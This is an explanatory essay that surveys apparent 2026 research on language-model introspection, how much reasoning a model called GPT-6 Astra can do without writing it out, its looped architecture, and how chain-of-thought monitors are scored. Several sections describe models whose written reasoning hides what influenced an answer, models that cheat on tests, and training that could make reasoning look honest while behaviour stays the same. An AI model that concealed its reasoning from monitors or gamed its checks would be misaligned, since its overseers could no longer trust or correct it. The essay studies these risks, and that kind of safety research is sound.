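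In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus normally called the word an accident. If he had also injected a vector representing "bread" into its activations before the word appeared, Opus tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on the text. The injection also made it wrong about its own intention.

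### What the models detect

Later studies reproduced the basic result in open models but reached different conclusions about what it means. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent responses, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 32%. Neither model reported an injection in a few dozen trials without one, but they named the right concept at most 14% of the time.

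When Qwen named the wrong concept, it output "apple" in 75% of cases. It gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked just to name a word. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but mostly can't identify what, so they default to a common word. If so, the same sentence can contain a real report that something is unusual and a stock answer about what it is.

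Injections also made Qwen more willing to agree with strange claims. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often at the same setting, so this willingness can't explain all its successes, but it probably explains some.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that a model can detect something unusual without detecting a change to its activations. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these trials as injections too. When the models had a separate option for manipulated prompts, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

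This shows that passing the original test isn't enough to establish that a model monitors its activations, but it leaves open whether models can do so. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a system could represent its own state correctly without identifying what caused it. Similarly, a person may know that a tune is in their head but not whether they heard it on the radio that morning.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a test that is harder to pass by agreeing. They injected a concept at one of ten marked places in a prompt and asked the model which place had changed, with "none" as an eleventh option. The software read the answer from the first token, so the model couldn't use its own writing as a clue.

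| Model | Named the right place | Said "none" when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten places would be right 10% of the time. Random vectors of the same size didn't work, and neither did putting the concept's name in the text at the marked place. A tendency to say yes can't explain these results, because it wouldn't help a model choose the right place.

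The scores are inflated, though, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts each model had located best in earlier trials. Llama's false alarms also depended heavily on the labels. When the ten places were labelled with digits in a random order, it reported a change in 87% of trials where there was none. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can identify the concept. *Latent Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence on this. It removed the injection before asking about it and found that, with some prompts, models' responses still carried information about which concept had been injected. The paper points out that this doesn't require a model to represent its own thoughts. Later processing may simply read the injected information while it's still there.

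The strongest evidence that a model's reports about itself are more than imitation of how people talk about their thoughts comes from comparing stages of training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought about 40% of the time after pretraining alone, whether or not there was one, as one would expect from imitation. After further training, it reported an injected thought mainly when there was one. Tests on another model, OLMo, traced this change to training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

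The same study found that Gemma could detect more than it usually reported. Removing the internal direction associated with refusals raised its detection rate from 11% to 64% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7%. A model's denial that it notices anything may therefore be partly a learned habit, perhaps because chatbots are trained to deny having thoughts.

### Tendencies that nobody described to the model

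Injected concepts are artificial, and users are more likely to ask about a model's general tendencies. Betley and colleagues found that models could describe tendencies they had acquired in fine-tuning, even though the training never described those tendencies. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained one model to choose risky gambles over safe ones, then asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety. All its scored answers correctly described the new tendency. Another model, trained to write insecure code, described that habit in 85% of its answers.

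These models can't have learned the answers from people's descriptions of them, because the tendencies didn't exist before the fine-tuning. But they could have given those answers without examining their own choices. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly the whole effect by adding a single vector to a model's activations. A general push towards risk could make a model choose gambles and also make it write "risk" when asked what it prefers. Researchers could check for this by asking the fine-tuned model what some other system prefers, much as Lederman and Mahowald asked about thoughts injected into another model.

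Either way, the answer is useful to an observer because it correctly predicts how the model will choose. It's weaker evidence of why the model made any single choice. A person may know that they are cautious with money and still be wrong about why they turned down a particular investment.

### People's mistaken reports of their own reasons

People also give confident but mistaken accounts of why they did things. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which researchers knew what had influenced people's behaviour because they had arranged it. In one, people afraid of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while hearing a recording of a calm heartbeat that they thought was their own. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were unrelated to them, but they didn't report being less afraid.

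In another study, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions shifted as a result. When Bem and McConnell asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions. They hadn't noticed any change, so they couldn't have explained it.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people usually don't observe the process behind a judgment. They instead ask themselves what would plausibly cause it, and they are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Similarly, the model explained an addition by describing how people carry the one. Inferring plausible causes in this way would also explain why one model's explanation of an answer predicts another model's behaviour almost as well as that model's own explanation does. If both models rely on the same general ideas about what leads to an answer, they will usually give similar reasons.

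Lederman and Mahowald draw the same comparison for injected thoughts, where the model really does detect something unusual but then makes up an account of what it was.

The comparison between people and language models is weaker in other respects. People apply their theories about human behaviour to themselves, and these theories can fit because people are human. For example, most people add on paper by carrying the one, so a person who gives that explanation is often right. A language model learned its theories from people's explanations, but its network may solve the same problem quite differently.

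The snake and essay studies also concern unnoticed influences on people's feelings and opinions. A model's chain of thought is more like the rough working a person writes while solving a problem than their later recollection of how they solved it, because the model can use it to reach the answer.

Researchers can test a model's explanation of a single decision much more directly than a person's, because they can give the model the same prompt hundreds of times, change one detail and count how often the answer changes. Nisbett and Wilson relied mainly on comparisons between groups, because the same person can't go through an experiment for the first time again under different conditions.

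## How much current frontier models depend on written reasoning

How much a person's written working reveals about their reasoning depends on whether they needed to write it. Most people multiplying 347 by 286 have to write down the intermediate results because they can't keep track of them all in their heads. They can multiply 3 by 4 without writing anything, so if a teacher asks for their working, they can write any steps that end in 12, whether or not they used them.

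Korbak and colleagues argue, and METR's tests with complex clues suggest, that a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory when a task is too hard to do in its activations alone. But on easier tasks, the model may not rely on the chain of thought. More tasks become easy in this sense as models get better at doing multi-step computation in their activations, without writing out the steps.

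In the drug example, comparing 30 patients with 60 takes so little work that a model may not need to write anything down. Suppose the user instead pastes in twelve trials with different doses, lengths and numbers of patients. A model that can't combine them all at once has to write down intermediate results, and a reader can see which trials it used. A more capable model might combine them without writing anything down. It could still write a page of reasoning, but that page wouldn't have to show what decided the answer.

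### Measuring what a model can do without writing

*Think Fast*, a study published in June 2026, measures how well models answer without writing out any steps. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it answers correctly half the time.

To find it, they fit a curve on which success falls as tasks get longer. If $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ is the model's horizon, the model's success rate is

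$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

where $b$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t = h$, the rate is one half. If $h$ is 3 minutes and $b$ is 0.5, the model solves a third of the tasks that take people 12 minutes, and two thirds of those that take 45 seconds.

*Think Fast* found that the horizon had been doubling about once a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, with a 95% interval from under one minute to just over an hour. The interval is wide partly because the time a task takes people is a crude measure of how hard it is for a model. People are slow at some tasks that a model does easily, and vice versa.

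### The estimate for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, researchers ran OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same tasks, but the method did not give a reliable estimate. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. Astra failed so few long tasks that the fitted curve was nearly flat. The curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours and implied, very implausibly, that without writing out any reasoning Astra could solve about 27% of tasks that take people 96 hours.

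The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes. They concluded that the true horizon was between 8 minutes and an hour, probably around 15 to 40 minutes.

They chose ten imaginary benchmarks to balance the ten on which Astra had scored almost perfectly. The table shows how much the result depends on that choice. Each estimate is the median over many random resamplings of the data.

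| Imaginary benchmarks added | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 to 37 minutes |

One critic objected that nothing in the data supports the zeros. Given Astra's actual scores, the critic wouldn't have been surprised if it had succeeded on 60% of tasks that take two to four hours. On this view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success rate doesn't fall with task length as the curve assumes. If it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes.

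The researchers replied that Astra does badly even on some fairly short tasks. For example, it solved only 15% of KenKen puzzles, in which the player fills a grid with numbers that satisfy arithmetic clues. Longer puzzles could easily bring its score to zero. That is a good reason to expect zeros on some long tasks, but not on all of them, so the upper end of the estimate is mostly an assumption. The lower end is better supported, because the estimate is still about 9 minutes after leaving out every benchmark where Astra's results vary too little and adding no hypothetical data. That figure is probably too low, because it excludes the tasks Astra does best.

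At the earlier rate of one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to 15 to 40 minutes would have taken two to four years. Reaching even 9 minutes would have taken about a year and a half.

The raw scores don't depend on any curve. Without written steps, the two models got these shares of the tasks right:

| Tasks | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
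| ARC-AGI-2 (finding the rule behind a visual pattern) | 1% | 55% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. On the lookup task, where each lookup depends on the one before, Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error, so ten dependent steps no longer require this model to write anything.

The researchers also added meaningless filler to the prompt, a count from 1 up to some limit. A count from 1 to 500 raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, although it still wrote no reasoning. Lanham and colleagues had found no such benefit from rows of dots in their 2023 model. Extra tokens give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, though they don't add layers. Filler made no difference to the lookups, where Astra was already perfect, and lowered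 its score on one set of strategic problems.

### The UK's measurement on mathematics

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, measured the same ability using only mathematics competition problems. Its first result appears in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

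UK AISI published a broader account in December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on it, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra could solve problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while no previously tested model had got beyond about 6 minutes. Astra's horizon was therefore roughly seven to nine times the comparison figure on both occasions.

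This measurement is easier to interpret than the one based on *Think Fast* because it covers a single subject. The two measurements also agree where they overlap. On the competition mathematics in the *Think Fast* tasks, Astra's success did fall with length, and its horizon was about 24 minutes (interval 17 to 41) without any imaginary benchmarks.

The agreement is less reassuring if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. A model can recall an answer without working it out, so one that had memorised solutions to hard problems would appear to have a long horizon for unwritten reasoning. UK AISI warned that such contamination might have inflated its September figure, and competition problems and their solutions are widely available online. Testing Astra on problems written after its training ended would show whether memorisation had inflated its apparent horizon.

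Both horizons are also specific to the people and tasks used to measure them. A problem that takes a strong competition student forty minutes might take someone else a week. Astra's horizon was about 6 minutes on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 seconds on KenKen, so its result in mathematics doesn't show how much medical or legal reasoning it could do without writing. And a horizon applies to a single answer. An agent that works for hours makes thousands of decisions, and it may be able to make each one without written reasoning even if it couldn't do the whole job that way.

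### Repeated computation inside the network

Astra's design may be one cause of its improvement. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, explains that part of the network uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. The activations go through the same block of layers several times instead of once, and the output of each pass becomes the input of the next without being turned into text. This saves money because a smaller network can do the work of a larger one.

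Suppose a network has 80 layers and runs 20 of them four times. The activations then pass through 80 + 3 × 20, or 140, layers in a row before anything reaches the page. In general, with $L$ layers, of which $m$ run $r$ times, the depth is

$$L + (r-1)m.$$

As long as $r$ is fixed, the depth is fixed too, so the theorem of Li and colleagues about transformers without a chain of thought still applies. A long enough series of dependent steps will require writing, although the series has to be longer than it would without looping. The theorem would no longer apply if a future model could keep looping for as long as a problem required.

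Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning readable. *What Is a Looped Transformer?* quotes him as saying that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two ...". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from this statement that Astra makes three or four loops, and notes that the number matters less if the design doesn't work well with many more loops.

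Pachocki's comparison is reassuring about absolute depth, but GPT-4 dates from 2023. Explaining the jump in September requires knowing how Astra compares with Sol. If one model had half GPT-4's depth and the other had twice GPT-4's depth, both would be within Pachocki's range, even though the second would be four times as deep as the first.

Tomek Korbak, who worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote that Astra's lower monitorability came from a jump in intelligence, not from its architecture or from direct pressure on the chain of thought. The system card's statement about architecture covers only how well the model can control what it writes. Neither statement shows how much the loops added to what Astra can do without writing. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without loops and compare the two.

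*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, estimates that the earlier trend would have put Astra's mathematics horizon at 5 to 9 minutes instead of 30. It agrees that OpenAI uses only a little recurrence, but suggests that something besides general capability has probably changed. These figures show a real gap, though contamination could account for some of it.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes tracking a system's design by calculating how much step-by-step computation it can do without writing any of it as readable text. Developers could calculate this before training. It would measure a network's capacity for unwritten reasoning, whereas a time horizon measures how much of that capacity the trained model uses.

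Several of the critics Kahn quotes worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, pointed out that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and asked for a common technical standard.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

A model that could do without writing might still write down everything a reader needs. Researchers therefore also measure monitorability, the degree to which an observer can identify relevant properties of a model's behaviour from what can be observed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations for this, run in 24 environments. In each, a second model acts as the monitor and answers a question about what the first one did. The evaluations are of three types:

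- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether it influenced the answer.
- **Process.** A problem has only a few valid solutions, for instance because the proof requires one of certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took.
- **Outcome.** The researchers can check some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

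*Monitoring Monitorability* defines the score as the share of positive cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. If a monitor flags 90% of the cases where a hint mattered and clears 80% of those where it didn't, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the negative ones.

Chance can distort the intervention tests, as it does ordinary hint tests. OpenAI samples each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. At first, the researchers kept every problem where the change seemed to have the intended effect. But a hint that does nothing will still look effective about half the time because of random variation, and the monitor then loses points for failing to find an influence that didn't exist. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, fixed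 this by using 18 of the 30 samples to decide whether the change had an effect and the other 12 to calculate the score. An apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run turned out to be mostly such noise.

Guan and colleagues also explain why OpenAI measures monitorability instead of faithfulness. A model doing a long multiplication may not write that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is an incomplete record of the computation, but a monitor can still follow it by filling in the missing fact. Monitorability is a sensible standard for catching misbehaviour. It is less useful for finding out why a model preferred drug A, because a monitor can predict many answers from general knowledge without identifying what produced them.

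Results in 2025 were mostly encouraging. Monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final output, and longer chains were easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning didn't noticeably reduce monitorability in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined. The clearest exception was very low monitorability in an evaluation of sycophancy. Agreeing with a user takes little reasoning, so the model doesn't need to write much about it.

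OpenAI also trained a family of models of different sizes and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Using the small model requires more computation or slightly reduces performance, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

### What changed with Astra

The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that Astra scored lower than Sol on these evaluations at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, which left out or weakened evidence the monitor needed and were more often empty or nearly empty. With both models set to medium effort, Astra scored below Sol in almost every environment.

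When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, most of the gap closed. A longer chain of thought from Astra is therefore usually about as informative as one of the same length from Sol. This fits the idea that Sol, the older model, wrote more because it needed to, but the evaluations didn't test that directly. The results would be the same if training had taught Astra to be brief.

In two environments, the gap remained even at longer lengths. One of these adds a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion changed how often Astra gave each answer, but its chain of thought presented what looked like an independent medical argument, the same pattern seen with the professor hint. However, Astra's final replies in this environment mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Across the evaluations as a whole, a monitor given only actions and replies did better with Astra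 than with Sol, while one given everything, including the chain of thought, generally did worse.

UK AISI also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models and had more unclear phrases. People could still generally follow it, and some of the odd phrases would probably make sense to someone who knew the context.

The institute had predicted some of this. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) described in *Loss of Oversight* how AI systems might become harder to audit and monitor. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

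### Pretraining, architecture and reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines this question by measuring two proxies for monitorability rather than monitorability itself. The first is how much a model can do without a chain of thought. The second is how well it can shape its reasoning text on request, which current models can do to some degree.

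Unwritten reasoning improved with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text. If the model gives the $i$-th of $N$ tokens the probability $p_i$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

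A plausible reason for the link is that people leave out steps when they write, so the next token in a textbook is often the result of a calculation that doesn't appear on the page. A model that predicts such tokens better has to do more of the calculation internally. If that is right, ordinary progress in pretraining will keep reducing the need for written reasoning, even if developers never use loops. In September, Pachocki had similarly told critics that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

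The finding on architecture complicates OpenAI's account of Astra without contradicting it. Some design changes improve unwritten reasoning, but Astra's few loops may have contributed little.

Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning text. This finding is less reassuring than the 2025 result, but the two studies measured different things. A model that can change its reasoning text on request may still write informative reasoning when not asked to change it. OpenAI calls the two proxies imperfect, but concludes that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

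### Training models to write out more

If Astra's reasoning is less informative mainly because it is shorter, developers could train models to write more. Pachocki lists this and monitoring activations as options in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that training can make models disclose more about what influenced their answers. Hase and Potts's training made GPT-OSS-120B far more open about hints that had changed its answers, and Jia and colleagues got models to reveal their shortcuts more often by changing how training updated the weights. A model's ability therefore doesn't determine how much it writes about the causes of its answers.

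Another method, which needs no training, is to ask the model follow-up questions. In its 2025 study, OpenAI asked models questions such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, with the original reasoning still in view. Monitors did better when they could read the reasoning the model wrote before answering the follow-up, especially if the original reasoning had been short, and gained less from the follow-up answer alone. These results were preliminary, and Mehta's trials showed that a follow-up question can also lead a model to report a hint that played no part.

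If training rewards reasoning that looks honest or harmless to a reader, a model can earn the reward by changing the text while its behaviour stays the same. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI tries to avoid strong direct pressure on chains of thought for this reason. Hase and Potts reduced the risk by rewarding reasoning that led an observer to correct predictions, which persuasive but false reasoning usually wouldn't do. Their gains were small without planted hints.

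Even successful training of this kind would replace one reason for trusting the text with a weaker one. A model that can't combine twelve trials without writing has to write out some of the work, whatever its training rewarded. If a model can combine them without writing but has learned to write out the steps anyway, its text is informative only to the extent that the habit carries over to the question it is answering.
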